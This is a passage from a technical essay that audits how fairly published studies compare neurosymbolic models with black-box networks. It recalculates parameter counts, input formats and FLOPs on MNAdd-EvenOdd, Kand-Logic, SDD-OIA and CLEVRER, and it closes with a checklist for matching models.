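According to the paper's text, the model processes the digits one at a time, but in the layer description both digits enter together. These two versions differ in their number of parameters. If the network received one 28-by-28 digit, its convolutions would output 128 × 3 × 3 = 1,152 numbers, and it would need only ten outputs. Its last layer would then have (1,152 + 1) × 10 = 11,530 parameters, and the whole network would have 176,106, compared with 218,356 for the version that takes both digits together.

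Whether a network sees the digits separately or together matters more than the 42,250 missing parameters. A network that reads each digit separately can't take the other digit into account, which is why the calculation above found only 36 readings. A network that sees both digits at once can output any pair of numbers with the right sum. Given a 0 and a 6, it could output any of seven pairs, such as 1 and 5 or 2 and 4. Of the 16 ordered training pairs, eight add up to 6 or 12, each of which can be written in seven ways, and eight add up to 10, which can be written in nine. Together they allow 7⁸ × 9⁸ consistent readings, or about 250 trillion.

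Most of these are irregular, and a network is unlikely to learn them, but some are simple. For example, the network could swap the two digits, reporting the left one as the right and the right one as the left. Every sum would still be correct, so training on all 100 pairs would not rule this out. A low concept score from the joint version might therefore reflect the input format as well as the rules, and two studies that both describe their model as "DeepProbLog on MNAdd-EvenOdd" could be measuring different things.

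The CLIP model's input on the digit task appears to be 1,024 numbers long. CLIP produces 512 numbers per image here, so this looks like two digits encoded separately. On Kand-Logic the input has 1,536 numbers, which fits three images. If so, the CLIP model received the digits already separated, while the black box received them in one picture. A difference between those two models could then come from CLIP's pretraining, the separation of the digits, or both.

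### Kand-Logic: nine crops against one picture

On Kand-Logic the gap in size is wider, and the networks have little in common. DeepProbLog receives each of the nine objects as a separate colour image of 28 by 28 pixels and applies the same small network to each. The network treats an image's 2,352 pixel values (28 × 28 × 3) as a plain list, without convolutions.

| DeepProbLog layer on Kand-Logic | Calculation | Parameters |
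|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 256 outputs | (2,352 + 1) × 256 | 602,368 |
| Fully connected, 128 outputs | (256 + 1) × 128 | 32,896 |
| Fully connected, 8 outputs | (128 + 1) × 8 | 1,032 |
| Total | | 636,296 |

The black box receives the three images side by side as a single 64 × 192 pixel image. Its total parameter count is consistent with five convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, each followed by pooling, and then three fully connected layers.

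| Black-box layer on Kand-Logic | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 16 filters | (3 × 9 + 1) × 16 | 448 |
| Convolution, 32 filters | (16 × 9 + 1) × 32 | 4,640 |
| Convolution, 64 filters | (32 × 9 + 1) × 64 | 18,496 |
| Convolution, 128 filters | (64 × 9 + 1) × 128 | 73,856 |
| Convolution, 256 filters | (128 × 9 + 1) × 256 | 295,168 |
| Fully connected, 512 outputs | (3,072 + 1) × 512 | 1,573,376 |
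| Fully connected, 64 outputs | (512 + 1) × 64 | 32,832 |
| Fully connected, 1 output | (64 + 1) × 1 | 65 |
| Total | | 1,998,881 |

The black box has 3.1 times as many parameters, but its task is harder. The crops come from bounding boxes, rectangles that mark where each object is, so DeepProbLog starts with nine objects already located and scaled to the same size. The black box has to find the objects, recognise them and compare them across three images, learning only from a yes-or-no label. We can't calculate in advance whether its extra parameters make up for this.

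A better-matched black box would receive the same nine crops, run one shared network over them and pass the outputs to a learned layer. If it still performed far worse, the rules would be a much more plausible explanation for the gap than they are now.

The count also reveals a gap in the description. The last layer listed has eight outputs, but an object needs six concept scores, three for shape and three for colour. Either the network has two spare outputs or the description omits a final layer that produces the concepts. A layer from eight units to six would add only (8 + 1) × 6 = 54 parameters, but anyone rebuilding the model would need to know about it, because the concept score evaluates its outputs.

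### SDD-OIA: a pretrained network against a new one

For the street scenes, the concept-predicting side uses ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Without its original output layer, ResNet-18 has 11,176,512 parameters. A layer from its 512 features to the 21 concepts adds (512 + 1) × 21 = 10,773, bringing the total to about 11.2 million. The black box has about 4.3 million parameters, starts from random values and learns from 6,820 street scenes.

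On these figures, the pretrained network is 2.6 times as large as the black box and was trained on far more images. The model built on it may still have had far fewer trainable parameters. The data release for *A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* includes precomputed ResNet-18 features for the SDD-OIA images, with 512 numbers per image. Researchers usually store features this way when they plan to keep the network frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it. The files don't prove that the reported experiments froze the network, but if the experiments did, training adjusted only the 10,773 parameters of the concept layer, and the black box had about 400 times as many trainable parameters.

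| SDD-OIA models | Concept-predicting network | Black box | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | About 11.2 million | About 4.3 million | Concept-predicting, 2.6 times |
| Trainable parameters if ResNet-18 was trained further | About 11.2 million | About 4.3 million | Concept-predicting, 2.6 times |
| Trainable parameters if ResNet-18 was frozen | 10,773 | About 4.3 million | Black box, about 400 times |

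This uncertainty affects how to interpret the black box's win on ordinary label F1. If the ResNet was trained further, the black box beat a larger, pretrained competitor, which would be impressive. If it was frozen, the competitor relied on features learned from photographs, while the black box could adapt all its layers to computer-generated streets. The black box also didn't have to reduce the scene to 21 concepts. Any of these differences could explain the result, so it is weak evidence that black boxes suit the task better. It does show that the mismatches in this study don't consistently favour the neurosymbolic side.

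Giving both sides the same stored features would remove most of the doubt. A direct layer from the 512 features to the four actions has (512 + 1) × 4 = 2,052 parameters and would take minutes to train. A slightly larger version with one hidden layer would show whether the direct layer is too weak.

### Settings that do not add up

The appendix also lists the ranges the researchers searched for training settings and the settings they chose. Some of the chosen values lie outside those ranges. This may be a misprint or a range left over from an earlier draft, or someone may have kept tuning certain models by hand after the planned search ended. Hand tuning would matter most for the comparison, because extra tuning can improve one model's score without any change in its design.

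The website contains a smaller error. Its emergency test has two conditions, one applying the original rule and the other the alternative, but both begin with "if there is no emergency". Taken literally, this means that both rules apply in ordinary driving and neither applies in an emergency. Judging from the surrounding text, the second condition should almost certainly begin "if there is an emergency". Anyone who copied the formula into a new model would be testing that model on the wrong rule.

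Questions like these are best settled in the code, which Bortolotti and colleagues have released. A short command can print each model's layers and count its trainable parameters, and the configuration files should contain the settings for each run. Readers should also check that the code is the version that produced the published results, since researchers often edit a repository after publication. If the code and the paper disagree, it is safest to ask the authors.

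### Which conclusions hold up

The main conclusion of Bortolotti and colleagues still holds after the audit. The shortcuts are a property of the task and its rules, so the 36 readings of MNAdd-EvenOdd exist regardless of how many filters a model has. The suite includes a program, countrss, that counts the shortcuts in a task without training a model. The mismatches between the models also make their shared failure more convincing. The models differed in size, input, pretraining and use of rules, but all learned poor concepts, so no single one of these choices is likely to be the cause.

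The conclusion is slightly less certain for the black box, which has no concept outputs. The researchers had to use a separate method to read the concepts from its internal activity, so a low score could mean either that the network lacks the concepts or that the method failed to find them.

The result also applies to models trained with little or no information about the concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports significantly better concepts on MNAdd-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic and BDD-OIA from a handful of labelled examples. Its method trains a model to satisfy the rules while accounting for how similar each input is to the labelled ones. In the digit task, a few labels can be enough if one network reads each digit separately. All the even digits then shift by the same amount, so one labelled 6 fixes all five of them, and one labelled 1 does the same for the odd digits. These two labels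 would reduce the 36 readings to the correct one. They would not be enough if the network read the digits jointly, because it could still read the same digit differently depending on its neighbour.

The comparison does not support a ranking of the model families. On each of the three tasks, the neurosymbolic model and the black box differed in at least three respects besides the rules, and it is often unclear which model those differences favored.

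| Difference | Where it occurs | Side it probably helps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied | All three tasks | Neurosymbolic |
| Objects already cropped | Kand-Logic | Neurosymbolic |
| Pretraining on ImageNet | SDD-OIA | Neurosymbolic |
| More trainable parameters | MNAdd-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic, possibly SDD-OIA | Black box, unless it memorises the training data |
| No need to pass through named concepts | All three tasks | Black box, on label scores |
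| Dropout in one model only | MNAdd-EvenOdd | Unclear |

Nobody has measured how large these advantages are, so we can't assume they cancel out. The CBM also has a linear prediction layer, which may be too weak for some of the rules. A poor result for that model would therefore be little evidence against concept bottlenecks in general.

None of these mismatches is a fault in a study of reasoning shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues published enough detail for others to find them, and their appendix includes some more closely matched runs. Many papers give only the name of an architecture and a final score, which would make an audit like this impossible.

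### A checklist for other papers

The same steps work for any published comparison. The first four need only the paper and a calculator.

1. Write down the claim the authors make, and separately the claim you want to use the paper for. The models may be matched well enough for one and not for the other.
2. For each model, record exactly what enters the first layer: image size, number of channels, whole scene or crops, raw pixels or features from another network.
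3. Recalculate the output size and parameter count of every layer. If a layer's output does not fit the next layer's input, or the last layer has the wrong number of outputs for the concepts, something is missing from the description.
4. List the parameters separately for the convolutions, the fully connected layers and any pretrained part, and note which of them training adjusts. A single total can hide a 34-fold difference in the opposite direction.
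5. Compare dropout, weight decay, learning rate, training length and number of runs. Check that the chosen settings fall within the ranges the authors say they searched.
6. Note who received concept labels, rules or bounding boxes, and whether a model could use the information if it had it.
7. Work out what a model with wrong concepts, or one that has merely memorised the possible answers, would score on each test. If it would score well, the test cannot support a claim about reasoning.
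8. Look up every contradiction in the released code and data, and record whether the files settle it or only suggest an answer.
9. For each difference you find, write down which side it probably helps. Then name the cheapest rerun that would remove it, such as giving both models the same stored features.

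## Matching the input and the perception network

A model can have an advantage before it does any reasoning. On Kand-Logic, for example, DeepProbLog received nine cropped objects while the black box received one wide picture. Input already cut into objects, weight sharing across those objects and pretraining all make perception easier, and a black-box network can use all three because none requires rules. If only the neurosymbolic model has them, researchers may credit the rules with an effect that came from easier perception.

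### Weight sharing in digit addition

Take the earlier pair of images, a 1 and a 2 with the label 3, to which DeepProbLog gave the correct sum a probability P of about 0.69. Let θ stand for the parameters of the digit network. If the same network reads both images, a small change in θ affects P in two ways:

dP/dθ = Σ w₁(a) · dp(a|x₁)/dθ + Σ w₂(b) · dp(b|x₂)/dθ

The weight w₁(a) is the amount by which P rises when p(a|x₁) rises by one unit, and w₂(b) is the same for the second image. Here w₁(1) is 0.85 and w₂(2) is 0.80, so the single label gives the shared network two strong training signals, one about what a 1 looks like and one about what a 2 looks like. If each position had its own network, each would receive only one of these signals. With 3,000 training pairs and equally common digits, a shared network trains on about 600 images of each digit, and a separate network for each position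 trains on about 300.

A shared network also treats both positions alike. If no training pair has a 7 on the left, the shared network learns about 7s from the right-hand images and can recognise them on the left, whereas a separate left-hand network has no 7s to train on.

A convolutional network that receives the joined picture lies between these cases. Its filters slide over both digits, so it learns strokes and curves only once. The first fully connected layer, however, treats the two positions separately. If DeepProbLog's digit network received the joined picture, this layer would get 704 numbers, of which 256 depend only on the left digit, 256 only on the right, and 192 come from patches that straddle the border. Each number has its own weights to the layer's 120 units, so the network has to learn again, in the 30,720 weights for the right digit, what it learns in the 30,720 for the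 left.

A fairer black box applies the same encoder to each image and passes both outputs to a learned layer, as the better of Manhaeve and colleagues' two black-box models does. The learned layer can still treat the left and right images differently because it has separate weights for each output. For a task like addition, researchers can prevent this by adding the two output vectors before the learned layer. The network's answer then doesn't depend on the order of the images, a property the neurosymbolic model already gets from the addition rule.

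### How object input reversed the CLEVRER ranking

Neurosymbolic models at first scored highest on CLEVRER, the benchmark of colliding objects. Yi and colleagues introduced one such model, NS-DR, along with the benchmark. Its neural networks detect the objects, predict their motion and translate the question into a short program, which a hand-written executor runs. NS-DR answered 42.2% of the counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 25.1% for the best neural baseline, MAC (V+). DCL, a later neurosymbolic model, raised the best score to 46.5%. These results fitted the view that counterfactual questions need explicit rules.

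In *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020) challenged that view with a model called Aloe. It takes 25 frames from each video, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. MONet, a network that learns without labels to divide images into objects, turns each frame into eight vectors, each meant to describe one object. A Transformer then takes all 200 vectors and the words of the question and produces the answer. During training, it also has to reconstruct hidden object vectors. Aloe has no named concepts or rules, so it is a black-box network whose input is already divided into objects.

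The researchers also replaced parts of Aloe one at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Counterfactual | Predictive | Explanatory | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-DR | 42.2 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| DCL | 46.5 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| Aloe | 75.6 | 87.5 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| Aloe without the hidden-object training | 68.7 | 82.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Aloe comparing objects within frames, then whole frames | 55.1 | 73.5 | 87.4 | 80.6 |
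| Aloe with ResNet features instead of objects | 32.4 | 58.3 | 66.1 | 74.9 |
| Aloe with a multilayer perceptron instead of the Transformer | 9.9 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 45.4 |

Aloe beat NS-DR by 33 points on counterfactual questions when it was given objects, but lost by 10 points when it was given ResNet features, which describe image patches instead of objects. Testing only the ResNet version would have led to the opposite conclusion about the value of rules.

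This swap was not perfectly matched either, because the two networks had different pretraining. The researchers pretrained the ResNet to answer questions about CLEVR, an older set of still images with similar shapes. MONet had learned to separate objects in frames from CLEVRER itself. The 43-point drop therefore reflects the loss of both the object vectors and their more suitable pretraining.

Object input alone was not sufficient. The multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers, received the same objects and had more parameters than the Transformer version (20 million against 15 million), but it scored 9.9% on counterfactual questions, about what random answers would score. *Solving Reasoning Tasks with a Slot Transformer* (2022) also fed learned object vectors to a Transformer without extra labels, but reached only 45.2%. The headings for predictive and explanatory questions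 in its results table appear to be swapped, since the NS-DR scores it lists for those two types are the reverse of those above.

The benchmark also limits what Aloe's lead can show. About 47% of the counterfactual questions concern the removal of an object that never hit anything, so the removal changes nothing. Ding, Hill and colleagues found that a program could answer about 45% of the others by reporting what happened in the video. The remaining questions, roughly 29% of the total (0.53 × 0.55), require counterfactual reasoning, and Aloe answered 59.8% of them correctly, well above chance. The paper doesn't report this figure for NS-DR or DCL, so Aloe's lead on the hard questions could be larger or smaller than 33 points.

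### Labels and the physics-based reply

A neurosymbolic model retook the lead on counterfactual questions in 2021. *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presented VRDP, which contains a small physics simulator. VRDP tracks the objects in a video, then adjusts each object's mass, velocity and bounciness until the simulated paths match the observed ones. To answer "what would happen without the cube?", it removes the cube and runs the simulation again. A program executor reads the answer from the result.

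The paper reports three versions of VRDP that use different amounts of labelled data. The next table lists the labels each model received besides the answers, and its counterfactual accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Source of objects | Extra labels | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC (V) | None, uses whole frames | None | 13.7 |
| MAC (V+) | Labelled objects | Object masks and attributes | 25.1 |
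| NS-DR | Supervised detector | Objects, attributes, question programs | 42.2 |
| DCL | Supervised detector | Objects, question programs | 46.5 |
| Aloe | MONet | None | 75.6 |
| VRDP, unsupervised objects | Slot Attention | 1,000 question programs | 75.7 |
| VRDP, supervised detector | Faster R-CNN | Objects, 1,000 question programs | 80.7 |
| VRDP, detector and attributes | Faster R-CNN | Objects, attributes, 1,000 question programs | 84.3 |

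Attributes are properties such as shape and colour, and question programs are the correct translations of questions into steps the executor can run. This list depends on whether one counts the labels used to train the detector. Ding, Hill and colleagues mention only question programs as DCL's extra labels, but Ding, Chen and colleagues also mark DCL as using a supervised detector, whose training required labelled objects.

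VRDP's reported gain of 11.5% on counterfactual questions is relative. Its accuracy was 84.3%, against 75.6% for Aloe, a gain of 8.7 percentage points. This compares the VRDP version with the most labels to a black box with none. The VRDP version that finds objects without labels is a much closer match. It scored 75.7%, practically the same as Aloe, whose runs had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Aloe was ahead by 3.7 points on predictive questions, 4.2 on descriptive and 13.6 on explanatory. Even in this comparison, VRDP had the advantage of the question programs and the built-in laws of motion.

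The physics helped more when data were scarce. When both models trained on 20% of CLEVRER, VRDP's counterfactual accuracy was more than five times Aloe's. The researchers also tested new questions about objects becoming heavier or lighter, with 25 videos for training. VRDP answered 75.6% of them correctly and Aloe 26.7%. The simulator already has a mass for every object, so VRDP only had to learn to connect the word "heavier" to it. This is a benefit of building in knowledge, but we can infer little from it about how well either model would learn a concept that the simulator lacks.

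The two MAC models show how input affects the accuracy of one older black-box model. When MAC also received object information and the accompanying labels, its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 42.9% on predictive questions and from 13.7% to 25.1% on counterfactual ones. On descriptive questions it rose by less than one point, so a test on those questions alone would have shown almost none of the benefit.

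### Later results with different object encoders

More recent work keeps Aloe's question-answering method and changes the steps before it. *SlotFormer* (2022) reproduced Aloe's results with 12 Transformer layers instead of 28, and used Aloe to answer questions from predicted object movements. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) followed the same procedure in *Causal-JEPA*. They trained a network to predict object vectors while hiding the past of some objects, so that it had to infer their movement from the others. They tried this with two object encoders, SAVi and VideoSAUR. VideoSAUR builds on DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images. The table shows counterfactual accuracy in per cent.

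| Objects hidden during training | SAVi | VideoSAUR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.1 | 47.7 |
| 1 | 43.1 | 49.7 |
| 2 | 60.2 | 50.3 |
| 3 | 43.8 | 63.6 |
| 4 | 34.1 | 68.8 |

With VideoSAUR, the change in training added 21 points while the encoder and the question-answering network stayed the same. That is about half the gap between Aloe's object and ResNet versions. A good training objective can therefore look like an advantage of the architecture if only one model is trained with it.

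The table also shows why giving two encoders the same number of hidden objects may not be fair. SAVi leads by 10 points with two hidden objects, but VideoSAUR leads by 35 with four, and by 8.6 when each encoder has its best setting. To find out which encoder is better, researchers should tune the number of hidden objects separately for each. None of these scores is directly comparable to Aloe's 75.6%, because here the question-answering network worked from predicted trajectories.

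### When object features make a black box worse

Object input does not help every network. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) compared their neurosymbolic model, NS-CL, with two neural networks, TbD and MAC, on the still images of CLEVR. TbD assembles small neural modules in an order set by the question, while MAC repeatedly directs its attention to parts of the image. Both normally work on features of the whole image. To match NS-CL's input more closely, the researchers built TbD-Object and MAC-Object, which received a list of object features extracted in the same way as for NS-CL. They also built versions that kept the whole image but used object masks to guide attention.

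| Model | Input | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TbD | Whole image | 99.1 | 54.2 |
| TbD-Object | Object features | 84.1 | 52.6 |
| TbD-Mask | Whole image with object masks | 99.0 | 55.0 |
| MAC | Whole image | 98.9 | 67.3 |
| MAC-Object | Object features | 79.5 | 51.2 |
| MAC-Mask | Whole image with object masks | 98.7 | 68.4 |
| NS-CL | Object features | 99.2 | 98.9 |

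Matching the input most literally made the black boxes 15 to 19 points worse. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the designs of TbD and MAC. TbD normally finds everything to the left of an object by using layers that spread attention across the image. In TbD-Object, those layers ran along a list of objects instead, so the result depended on the list's arbitrary order. MAC's attention does not depend on the order, but it is poorly suited to counting.

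Aloe, a Transformer, scored much higher with object inputs than TbD-Object and MAC-Object. Ding, Hill and colleagues gave it correct object masks on CLEVR, and it reached 99.5%. The tests differed because Aloe had perfect masks and learned its own object features, but its score shows that a black box can do very well on CLEVR with objects as input. The low scores of TbD-Object and MAC-Object are therefore evidence only about those two networks.

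The column for 10% of the data supports NS-CL more strongly. The versions with masks also had the object locations, yet the better of them scored 68.4%, compared with 98.9% for NS-CL. Object locations alone cannot explain a gap of that size. Mao and colleagues give a more plausible explanation, that NS-CL already has written instructions for operations such as counting, while TbD and MAC have to learn them.

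Nam and colleagues found a similar loss outside question answering. In Push-T, a simulated robot has to push an object into a target position. A model that planned with 196 image patches succeeded in 91.3% of trials. When they replaced the patches with object vectors and kept the same predictor, success fell to 60.7%, although both versions started from the same DINOv2 features. A different predictor and training with hidden objects raised success to 88.7%. The final model used about 1% as many input numbers as the patch model and planned more than eight times faster, and these savings may justify a loss of under three points.

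The type of question matters too. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) compared several object-centred models with plain DINOv2 features. The object-centred models were competitive on unfamiliar images and on questions such as how many objects there would be if two were added. They did worse at telling a correct caption from one with swapped attributes or objects. On yes-or-no counterfactual questions, a model given no image did best. A question-only baseline takes little compute, and without one, researchers could mistake a pattern in the wording of the questions for an effect of the input.

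### Pretraining and the choice of backbone

A backbone is the standard network on which a perception network is built, such as ResNet-18. Its effect on results varies widely. When Mao and colleagues started NS-CL's ResNet from random values instead of ImageNet weights, accuracy on CLEVR fell only from 98.9% to 98.2%. CLEVR's shapes are clean, so pretraining adds little. The choice of backbone can matter far more in scenes with complicated textures. On such scenes, *Object-centric Learning with Cyclic Walks between Parts and Whole* (2023) reports that the original Slot Attention scores 59.2% at grouping pixels into objects, and that a version with a deeper ResNet encoder scores 91.3%. A neurosymbolic model that relied on the weaker version would receive badly separated objects, and evaluators might wrongly attribute the resulting errors to its rules.

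The differences are smaller among concept-bottleneck models, but often as large as the improvements that papers report. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a CBM trained on the bird task with two backbones. Its species accuracy was 70.8% with Inception, an older convolutional design, and 68.3% with ResNet-18. Concept accuracy hardly changed (95.6% and 95.1%).

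Matching backbones matters because published CBMs use different ones. ProbCBM, which predicts a range of uncertainty for each concept, scored 71.8% with ResNet-18. It leads the CBM by 1.0 point when the CBM uses Inception and by 3.5 points when the CBM also uses ResNet-18, so the mixed comparison hides most of ProbCBM's advantage. Another variant, IntCEM, was less sensitive to the backbone, scoring 75.7% with ResNet-18, 76.2% with ResNet-34 and 77.0% with Inception. Galliamov and colleagues caution that more runs are needed to establish whether those differences are real.

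They avoid the problem by comparing each model only with the same model trained with their new penalty, which limits how much the concepts reveal about the input. They also repeat the test on both backbones, with these accuracies in per cent.

| Backbone | CBM | CBM with the penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 70.8 | 72.7 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 70.3 | 2.0 |

Changing the backbone shifts both scores by about the same amount, so the gain from the penalty hardly depends on which backbone is used. If the researchers had tested the plain CBM on ResNet-18 and the new version on Inception, the gain would have appeared to be 4.4 points.

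### Trained perception against prompted foundation models

Pretraining has its largest effect when one side uses a foundation model, a very large network trained on general data. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of supplying symbols to a program that computes the answer. In Scallop and a similar system called ISED, a small network learns the symbols from the task's training data. In the other approach, a foundation model receives a written prompt with a few examples and names the symbols without further training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the best of up to eleven prompted models for each task.

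| Task | Scallop | ISED | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5 | 92.3 | 86.0 (GPT-4o) |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6 | 2.3 | 71.0 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Family relationships in text | 40.0 | Not tested | 79.0 (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) |
| Questions about CLEVR images | 75.0 | Not tested | 90.0 (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) |
| Leaf species | 81.1 | 82.3 | 50.9 (GPT-4o) |

In the digit task, both sides receive each digit as a separate image, so the crops match. If errors are independent and never cancel, Scallop's 97.5% accuracy on the total of five digits implies about 99.5% accuracy per digit, and GPT-4o's 86.0% implies about 97.0%. The program therefore turns a 2.5-point difference in per-digit accuracy into an 11.5-point difference in answer accuracy.

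Choosing the best prompted model after seeing the results favours prompting. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the researchers ran on all five tasks, scored 76.5% on CLEVR, only 1.5 points above Scallop's 75.0%. Scallop's score also doesn't represent trained systems well, since NS-CL had reached 99.2% on the full CLEVR dataset six years earlier. The foundation models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better on every task.

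Scallop's lead on handwriting also depended on clean images. When Stein and colleagues added 3% random noise, the trained approach lost 21 points on handwritten arithmetic and the prompted one lost 6. They conclude that training on a small dataset encourages overfitting. That is reasonable, but the foundation models also had far more parameters and pretraining data, which may have included images from these public datasets.

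Both sides use programs, so the table compares ways of doing perception and cannot show what the programs contribute. To test that contribution, the researchers ran Gemini 2.0 Flash with and without a program on the family and CLEVR questions. Without one, the model reasoned through the answer in words. The version with the program was more accurate, especially on long chains of family relationships. Because the same pretrained model did the perception in both versions, this is much better evidence for the value of explicit rules than a comparison between Scallop and an untrained black box would be.

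### What to hold equal

Every model should receive the same images or video frames at the same resolution, even if one processes them differently afterward. If one model needs smaller images, the others should also be run at that size at least once. Aloe used frames of 64 by 64 pixels, and a rival given sharper frames could outperform it simply because small objects are easier to detect in them.

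If one model receives crops, every model should receive the same crop files, computed once. Each model should apply one shared encoder to all of them. The crops need to come with each object's position and size, because cutting out an object removes the information about where it was. Mao and colleagues attached features of the whole scene to each object for this reason. The black box also needs an architecture that accepts a set of objects in any order, such as a Transformer. Running it on the whole image as well and reporting both scores is worthwhile, because TbD and MAC scored much lower when they switched to objects.

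In a fair comparison, every perception network starts from the same pretrained weights, and the features come from the same layer. The weights are either frozen in all models or trainable in all of them. Freezing them makes the comparison easy to check, because researchers can publish the features. But it may put a black box at a disadvantage if it would benefit from adapting its early layers, so a second run with all weights trainable is useful if the budget allows.

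Sometimes the models cannot use the same input. For example, a program executor may need a list of objects, while the best black box uses the whole image. Researchers can then test each kind of reasoning with each kind of input, in a two-by-two design like the earlier example with two perception networks. If the rules improve performance by about the same amount with either input, the input is unlikely to explain the result. If the gains differ, researchers should report both.

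In the CLEVRER results, one cell of such a test is still empty (counterfactual accuracy in per cent):

| Model | Objects found without labels | Supervised detector |
|---|---|---|
| Aloe | 75.6 | Not reported |
| VRDP | 75.7 | 80.7 |

The supervised detector raised VRDP's score by 5.0 points, which put it 5.1 points ahead of the published Aloe. Neither paper reports how much the detector would raise Aloe's score on CLEVRER. If Aloe gained as much, VRDP's lead would shrink to 0.1 points, and the physics simulator would have added almost nothing to counterfactual accuracy on the full dataset.

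## Matching size: parameters, depth, width and computation

Even when every model receives the same images and pretrained weights, researchers have to decide how large each network should be. They usually match the number of trainable parameters, but using another measure of size can change which model is larger. In the audit of MNAdd-EvenOdd, the black box had 1.9 times as many parameters as the DeepProbLog network, but the DeepProbLog network takes 2.5 times as much arithmetic to run.

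### Formulas for parameters and FLOPs

FLOPs, or floating-point operations, measure how much arithmetic a model does in one run. The table lists FLOPs alongside the parameter formulas used in the audit.

| Layer | Trainable parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (fully connected), n inputs and m outputs | (n + 1) × m | 2 × n × m |
| Convolutional, C input channels, F filters k pixels wide, applied at H × W positions | (C × k² + 1) × F | 2 × C × k² × F × H × W |

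*PowerMLP* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) derives the operation count for a dense layer. With n inputs, each output takes n multiplications, n − 1 additions and one more addition for the offset, or 2n operations. A convolutional layer computes the same kind of sum for every filter at every position, so it uses each weight many times per image, while a dense layer uses each weight once.

A layer with fewer parameters can take more computation. In the audited black box, the second convolution has 4,640 parameters and takes 3.6 million FLOPs, while the first dense layer has 401,536 parameters and takes 0.8 million.

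The formulas leave out pooling and simple activation functions. Some software counts a multiplication and an addition together as one multiply-accumulate, so its figures are about half as large.

### Matching the digit models by their totals

The simplest way to match the two digit models in parameter count is to shrink the black box. Cutting its first dense layer from 128 units to 66 reduces the total to 217,365 parameters, within 0.5% of DeepProbLog's 218,356. But the convolutions stay as thin as before, and the gap in computation grows slightly.

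One can also match both totals at once by widening the two convolutions from 16 and 32 filters to 28 and 56 and cutting the first dense layer to 36 units.

| Digit model | All parameters | Convolutional parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog network | 218,356 | 164,576 | 12.4 million |
| Black box as published | 415,827 | 4,800 | 4.9 million |
| Black box with 66 units | 217,365 | 4,800 | 4.5 million |
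| Black box with wider convolutions and 36 units | 215,655 | 14,448 | 12.3 million |

The last black box is within 1.5% of DeepProbLog on both totals, but DeepProbLog has 11 times as many convolutional parameters. The two networks also differ in depth, filter size and dropout.

Both matched versions therefore show how well this kind of black box does on a fixed budget, which is about 218,000 parameters for one version and the same number of parameters plus 12 million FLOPs for the other. Researchers should also run the original black box, because a smaller dense layer may memorise less of the training data and score higher.

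### What depth and width do

Doubling the number of hidden layers in a network roughly doubles the number of parameters between them, while doubling the width of those layers roughly quadruples it. A dense layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,792 parameters, enough for fifteen layers with 64 inputs and 64 outputs.

Extra width lets a layer compute more features, while extra depth lets later layers build on the results of earlier ones. In a convolutional network, depth also helps determine how much of the image affects each unit. After DeepProbLog's three convolutions, each output depends on a patch of 22 by 22 pixels, which covers most of a 28-by-28 digit image. After the black box's two convolutions and their pooling steps, the patch is only 10 by 10. The black box's dense layers therefore have to combine information from small patches to recognize a digit, and widening the convolutions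 doesn't make those patches larger.

How much depth matters depends on the task. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) varied the depth and width of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that predicted the air pressure on a wing section. Among the smaller networks, those that kept all 11 hidden layers did best. Other tasks may favour shallower networks. Structure can also matter more than size. Aloe's perceptron had more parameters than the Transformer it replaced but did far worse.

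Even the number of layers can be unclear. Jaraiz and colleagues list three inputs and 11 hidden layers of 256 units for their full-sized MLP, but its published total of 725,249 parameters fits four inputs and 12 such layers. The software may count only the connections between hidden layers, which would give 11 for a network with 12. Anyone matching depth should print the network and check its layers.

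### The cost of a rule layer

The rules for adding two digits have no trainable parameters. Computing the probability of every sum requires multiplying 100 pairs of probabilities and adding up the products for each sum. This takes 181 operations, which is negligible next to the 12.4 million operations in DeepProbLog's perception network.

The same rules can require much more computation when the numbers are larger. Two four-digit numbers have 100 million possible digit combinations. A program that multiplied eight probabilities for each combination would need about 800 million operations, about 16 times as many as the perception network would need for the eight images. A program that adds column by column and carries the one needs far fewer. Both programs have zero parameters, so comparing parameter counts wouldn't reveal this difference.

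FLOPs can also understate how long rules take to run. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured six systems that combine neural networks with symbolic or probabilistic reasoning. In one of them, AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a program that deduces geometric facts, the symbolic part accounted for 19.3% of the FLOPs but 63.8% of the running time, so each symbolic operation took about seven times as long as a neural one. Graphics processors (GPUs) are built for large, regular matrix multiplications, while logical reasoning jumps around in memory. Studies that include rules should therefore report measured running time on named hardware as well as FLOPs.

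The share of running time spent on the symbolic part also depends on the size of the network. In LINC, another of the six systems, this share was 34.8%. With a smaller language model it was 65.5%, while accuracy stayed about the same.

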